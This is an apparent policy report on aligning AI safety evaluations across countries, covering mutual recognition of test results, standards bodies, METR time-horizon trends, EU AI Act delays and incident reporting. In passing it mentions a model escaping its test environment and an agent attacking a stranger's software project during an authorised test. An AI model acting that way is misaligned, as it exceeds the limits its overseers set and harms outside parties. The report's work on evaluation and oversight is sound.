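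Language matters because many attacks start with a message that tricks an employee. A high score for writing deceptive emails in English does not show how well the model would deceive someone in Polish. The model's safeguards may also be weaker in other languages, a problem described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). The risk in another language could therefore be higher or lower than the English result, so the model also has to be tested in the local language.

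Legal conclusions don't transfer between jurisdictions, even when both accept the same facts. The EU's test is whether the remaining risk is acceptable, while California applies its own definition of catastrophic risk. Research cited by Schwab and colleagues found that California's main legal categories of harm have no direct counterpart in EU law.

The same problem arose in the language exercise, where one prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian graders found the test invalid under Canadian law because the poem's copyright had expired there in 2016. In the UK it lasts until the end of 2035, so an answer that is harmless in Canada could be unlawful there.

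Sharing a test report can save more than half the work, even when each authority requires additions. Suppose the common part of an evaluation takes 45 staff-days, and the additions take 10 for the EU, 15 for the UK and 5 for California. Three separate evaluations would take 165 staff-days, while one shared evaluation with the three additions would take 75. To make sharing possible, the laboratory should put measurements and legal conclusions in separate parts of the report, so that each authority can use the measurements without accepting another country's judgement.

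### Who is building common standards

OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit best known for supporting open-source software, hosts it. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, Appia will turn international standards into open, modular specifications that assessors can check. "Modular" means that one company could reuse another's evidence. For example, a supplier of the invoice-paying agent could rely on the developer's evidence about the model and test only what it had added. Appia can make evidence easier to compare, but it cannot require regulators to accept that evidence.

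On 21 September 2026, OpenAI made a broader proposal in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. It calls for a mechanism to make national and international standards for frontier models compatible, and for common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. OpenAI also wants the United States to lead on global standards. The proposal followed talks between the United States and China, according to *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (Curi, 2026). *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the proposal covers AI that improves itself and came days before OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to brief the UN Security Council.

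Altman had already proposed an international forum in July. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he pointed to aviation safety rules, financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as models. SiliconANGLE called enforcement the open question. The IAEA sends inspectors to nuclear sites, whereas international financial standards mostly depend on national regulators to apply them. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went beyond measurement by arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Countries could adopt the common measurements without agreeing on any such limit.

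ISO and IEC have the widest membership. Their joint committee on AI includes both the United States and China, and OpenAI takes part in its work. Besides its vocabulary standard, the committee has been developing ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI systems. Unlike an informal agreement between institutes, an ISO/IEC standard can carry weight in trade disputes. But a new standard often takes about three years to write, so the committee is better suited to setting terms, report formats and quality rules than to specifying particular hacking exercises.

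On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a political commitment called the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, did not sign, and neither did Google and Meta, two of the largest developers.

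On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. The UN includes almost every state, but a year is very short for negotiating a binding agreement. Negotiators could more easily agree on a common format for incident alerts, which every country could use regardless of the limits it sets.

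### Objections to alignment

Critics worry that common standards will be only as strict as the least ambitious member accepts. The phrase "where appropriate" in the Paris Call shows how this can happen, since it lets each company decide that outside testing is not appropriate for its own model. The risk is much smaller when countries share only a testing method, because each country can still set a stricter limit or ask for more tests.

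Accepting test results from other countries could even raise standards in some places. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that developers can cheaply offer the same model everywhere while giving detailed safety documents only to the EU. If other countries accepted the EU version of a report, developers could no longer cite the cost of preparing a separate one as a reason to provide none. However, finance ministries may treat the common tests as sufficient and stop paying for local ones. An agreement should therefore state that it sets a minimum and list the tests it doesn't cover.

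Others fear that American companies and institutes will write the rules. NIST says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the US centre founded the network, that its work there should "reflect American values" and that it will keep advocating for US interests. OpenAI also wants American leadership and hopes to turn practices, including its own, into standards. A common method could then favour American models, for example by using prompts or tools that suit them best.

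In practice, the United States has played a smaller part in the network than this suggests. Nine other members conducted the second and third exercises, although the third used the US centre's version of Cybench. Singapore led much of the work, and Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks. Other members can reduce American influence by publishing test code, letting several institutes design the exercises and keeping developers out of decisions about thresholds. They also need some testing capacity of their own, in case a foreign institute has to wait for access to a new model, as the British one did in September 2026.

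China's absence from the network is harder to resolve. Chinese developers make some of the most capable models outside the United States, and people in many countries use them. Members can test these models without China's help, as the American and British institutes did with Kimi K3, but they cannot see internal models or make the developers fix a problem. Inviting China into all of the network's work would be risky, because members would have to share hacking exercises with a state whose hackers they are trying to stop.

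China can still take part in the less sensitive work. It already helps write vocabulary and quality standards at ISO and IEC, and a shared format for incident reports would not reveal anyone's exercises. China and other governments could also exchange urgent warnings, for example when a model has escaped from its test environment. For now they would gain little from recognising each other's test results, because China's compulsory tests mainly measure what a chatbot says, not whether it can break into a network.

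An authority has little reason to trust a foreign score if it cannot see the test exercises, but sharing them widely would let developers train their models on them. The Common Criteria partly solve this problem. Laboratories keep their detailed evaluation reports confidential, the certification body publishes a shorter report, and members periodically check how the other bodies work. AI institutes could similarly let a few cleared foreign experts watch an evaluation and inspect a random sample of its exercises. This would not work for exercises that an intelligence agency refuses to show to anyone abroad. An authority should treat a foreign score on those exercises as a reason to run its own tests, not as a result it can accept.

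## Keeping standards and tests up to date

Even a test that many governments accept is useful only while it can distinguish strong models from weak ones. Models now improve much faster than committees write standards, so a government that adopts a framework also has to decide who will revise it, how often and on what evidence.

### Two speeds

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of the tasks AI models can complete half the time doubles about every 3.6 months. For the best public models, that length is now about 27 hours of a skilled person's work. If the trend held, it would double ten times, growing by a factor of about 1,000, while a standard that takes three years to write was being prepared. A test whose hardest tasks are four times as long as today's models can manage would last two doublings,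 or about seven months.

The trend has not always been this fast. METR (2026) put the doubling time at about seven months for the period from 2019 to 2025. The table shows how much task length would grow at each rate during four pieces of work:

| Work | Time taken | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling | Growth at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The UK institute's security changes after its August 2026 incident report | About 2 months | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
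| Turning the UK's AI security code into a European standard | About 10 months | 7 times | 2.7 times |
| Writing a typical ISO/IEC standard | About 3 years | 1,000 times | 35 times |
| The first harmonised standard for the AI Act, from request to citation | 3 years and 5 months | 2,700 times | 58 times |

Even at the slower rate, a test written at the start of a three-year process would be far too easy by the end.

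### What the trend covers

METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model on the tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = slope × (log(horizon) − log(task length))

Here p is the model's chance of success, and the time horizon is the task length at which p is 50 per cent. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model works, since models usually finish much faster than people. A model's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

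Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. The November update added tasks that need more judgement, and models did worse on these. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

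Forecasters disagree about whether the pace will last. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, put growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

Multiplying task length by the same factor may also not add the same difficulty each time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for the systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

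Long horizons are also hard to measure. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, but a thousandfold increase would take the horizon to 27,000 hours, or more than 13 years of full-time work. Nobody could time people on such a task, so the measure would stop working before a three-year standard was finished.

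The sharpest criticism of the trend is that it exaggerates what models can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a good reason not to treat the horizon as a measure of harm. But automated tests will still become outdated almost as quickly, because they consist of the same tidy, checkable tasks on which models improve fastest.

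For planning revisions, the doubling time matters more than the exact horizon, and it also seems more robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats human completion times. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time would still be biased if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which the check could not rule out. A regulator can reasonably use the trend to set review dates, but should not use a horizon in hours as a legal threshold.

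### What late standards have cost the EU

The EU has postponed part of its AI Act because the standards for it were late. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems by April 2025. They missed that date and then an extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). Many companies were therefore due to take on duties from 2 August 2026 without agreed standards for meeting them.

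Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, dates the Commission's proposal to amend the Act to 19 November 2025. The EU adopted the amendment on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. It moved two dates:

| Systems covered | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
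| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the "heavier than expected" burden on companies both to late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and systems for conformity assessment.

Job applicants will go another 16 months without the Act's protection against faulty screening software. Some will wait longer, because systems already on the market when the duties begin have to comply only once their design changes significantly, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A product launched in November 2027 could stay outside the rules for years. Companies that prepared for the original date spent money earlier than competitors that waited.

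The Commission had wanted the duties to start 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other tools were available. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. The Commission's plan would have spared companies from having to comply before standards were available, but it would also have given companies on the drafting committee a reason to work slowly. Fixed dates remove that reason, but they might be postponed again, because the EU also wants further standards that combine the AI Act with existing product rules. These are supposed to build on the Act's harmonised standards, and only one of those existed by October 2026.

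Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the amendment did not delay the duties for general-purpose models. Providers of those models could already use the Code of Practice, so there was no need to postpone their duties until a committee had produced standards.

### Faster revision and its price

Most requirements in a security standard, such as having two people approve access to model weights, will make sense for years, but a set of hacking exercises may be obsolete within months. A framework can therefore keep its requirements in the main text and put its tests in an annex that an agency can replace without a new law. The main text might require developers to find out whether a model can attack a small company network on its own. The annex would specify the exercises, the token budget and the scoring.

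Letting an agency update the tests reduces democratic control. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 50 million, for example, could push several models over the threshold for SL4, even though it looks like a technical correction. The agency should therefore publish its reasons for a change, hold a short consultation and let legislators decide how much risk is acceptable.

Replacing a test also makes new results harder to compare with old ones. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, it did not retest models from before 2023, so it had to combine old and new estimates to compare the long-term trends. An agency can limit this problem by running both versions of a test on each of several models before it switches. It should include open-weight models, because it can keep copies of them after developers withdraw their older products.

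Private item banks, which are collections of unpublished test tasks, stop developers from training on the questions, but models can still become too capable for the tests, and replacements get more expensive as tasks get longer. If an institute wanted 50 tasks at four times the present horizon, or about 108 hours each, and paid three experts $100 an hour each to attempt every task, timing them would cost about $1.6 million, for a test that may stay useful for seven months. The next set, with tasks four times as long again, would cost about $6.5 million. METR's finding that models cannot yet design useful evaluations suggests that people will have to do most of this work. An institute could save money by timing only the parts of a long task, but it would then have to show that a model that can do the parts can also do the whole task.

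If a test has an expiry date, somebody has to decide whether it still works. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, which is much too slow for a list of test tasks. A test annex could expire after a year, or as soon as any model completes 80 per cent of the tasks. If the agency misses the deadline, however, the duty tied to the test could disappear, which would reward anyone who delays the replacement. A safer rule would keep the old test in force after the expiry date, but a low score would no longer exempt a model from protection.

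Standards bodies also have quicker procedures. ISO and IEC can issue a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full standard and lasts for a limited time. NIST began a pilot project in 2025 to write "zero drafts". It collects suggestions from the public, prepares a fairly complete text and offers it to a standards body as a starting point. Committees can then skip much of the early work, but they still have to debate, revise and approve the text. Provisional texts have usually had less scrutiny, and whoever writes the first draft strongly influences the final one.

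### Agreeing on good practice first

The quickest option is for testers and developers to agree on what works first and write the formal standard later. The international network of testing institutes did this with its guidance on automated benchmarks. Its members listed open questions in February 2026 and had published advice on three topics by July, according to UK AISI.

In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute argues that recent progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems. Drawing on three years of testing and research, it sets out the technical practices it considers most urgent and invites developers to help establish them.

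The paper's most important point for regulators is that risks now emerge during development, before any release test. If a company uses a new model internally for four months before releasing it, a model that matched the frontier at the start could be a full doubling behind by release. Outside testers would then be measuring the risk after the model had already had access to the company's systems.

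A framework that covers development therefore needs different triggers for testing. A regulator could require a first round of tests before staff start to use a model, another before the model gets internet access or permission to change the company's code, and further rounds after substantial training. These tests could be shorter than a release evaluation because they are meant to decide the next step. They would still interrupt research, and a company that trains several models at once would need a permanent testing team.

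Good practice is quick to agree on because it is voluntary. The institute cannot compel developers to follow it, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that the institute's early access to models has come under threat. Developers may also agree most readily to what they already do, so the agreed practice could describe current habits and leave out the harder improvements.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants firmer rules. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's framework, including insufficient controls on training, containment and the use of models before release. The committee says that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a company and the government disagree about safety, and that regulation must become more flexible to keep pace with the technology.

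Parliament could combine the two approaches by requiring developers to control risks during development and letting the institute's guidance describe how. A developer could depart from the guidance if it showed that its own method worked equally well. This would give the guidance some legal weight while keeping it easy to change, though developers might be less candid than when they cooperate voluntarily.

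### Learning from incidents

Scheduled reviews catch weaknesses that somebody expected. Incident reports can reveal the others, provided that an investigator works out why the framework failed to prevent the event:

| What the investigator finds | What needs to change |
|---|---|
| The company broke a rule | Enforcement |
| The company followed the rule, but the safeguard failed | The safeguard or the way testers check it |
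| A test showed the danger, but nobody acted | The duty that follows from the test result |
| No rule or test covered the event | The framework's categories |

Safeguards and tests can be updated quickly after an incident. Within about two months of the report on its incident, the UK's AI Security Institute had changed its safeguards and test design and published the changes so that other testers could learn from them. A standards body could have put those changes into a provisional annex within weeks.

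Regulators will need to sort incident reports by importance. The Carnegie report on California's law predicts that AI incidents will become more frequent and more serious, and lists how to sort incident information among the choices that will shape the law's effects for years. An office with few staff should give priority to severe incidents and to new kinds of failure, even small ones. A report of a new kind of failure usually adds more to a revision of standards or tests than another report of a familiar one.

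The number of incidents a company reports is a poor measure of its safety, because a company that reports none may be looking less carefully than one that reports ten. A regulator that penalised companies for each report would soon receive fewer reports. It should instead penalise concealment and ask every company for the same details, including the model version, its permissions, the safeguards in place and any relevant earlier tests. The UK has no mandatory incident reporting, so its institute learns mainly from its own incidents and from what companies choose to disclose.

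### Signs that a framework is out of date

The most obvious sign that a test may be out of date is that every model passes it. The models may all be safe, or the test may have stopped detecting the problem. Testers can check by including a model that should fail, such as one with its safeguards removed. If that model passes a test of safeguards, the agency should withdraw the test.

Another sign that a framework needs updating is that incidents fall outside its categories. A framework that covers only theft and criminal misuse has no category for an agent that attacks a stranger's software project during an authorised test. Officials may file such an event under "other" and forget it. An agency could commit to reviewing its categories whenever more than, say, one report in ten is filed under "other", or after a single serious incident that fits no existing category.

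Finally, developers may test more strictly than the rule requires. If the annex sets a minimum of 10 million tokens per attempt and most developers use 50 million, they probably consider the minimum too low to show what their models can do. Their practice also shows that at least large companies can afford the stricter test. But if the agency makes every voluntary improvement mandatory, developers may stop making improvements or stop telling anyone about them. The agency should raise the minimum only when the stricter test changes the conclusion about at least some models.
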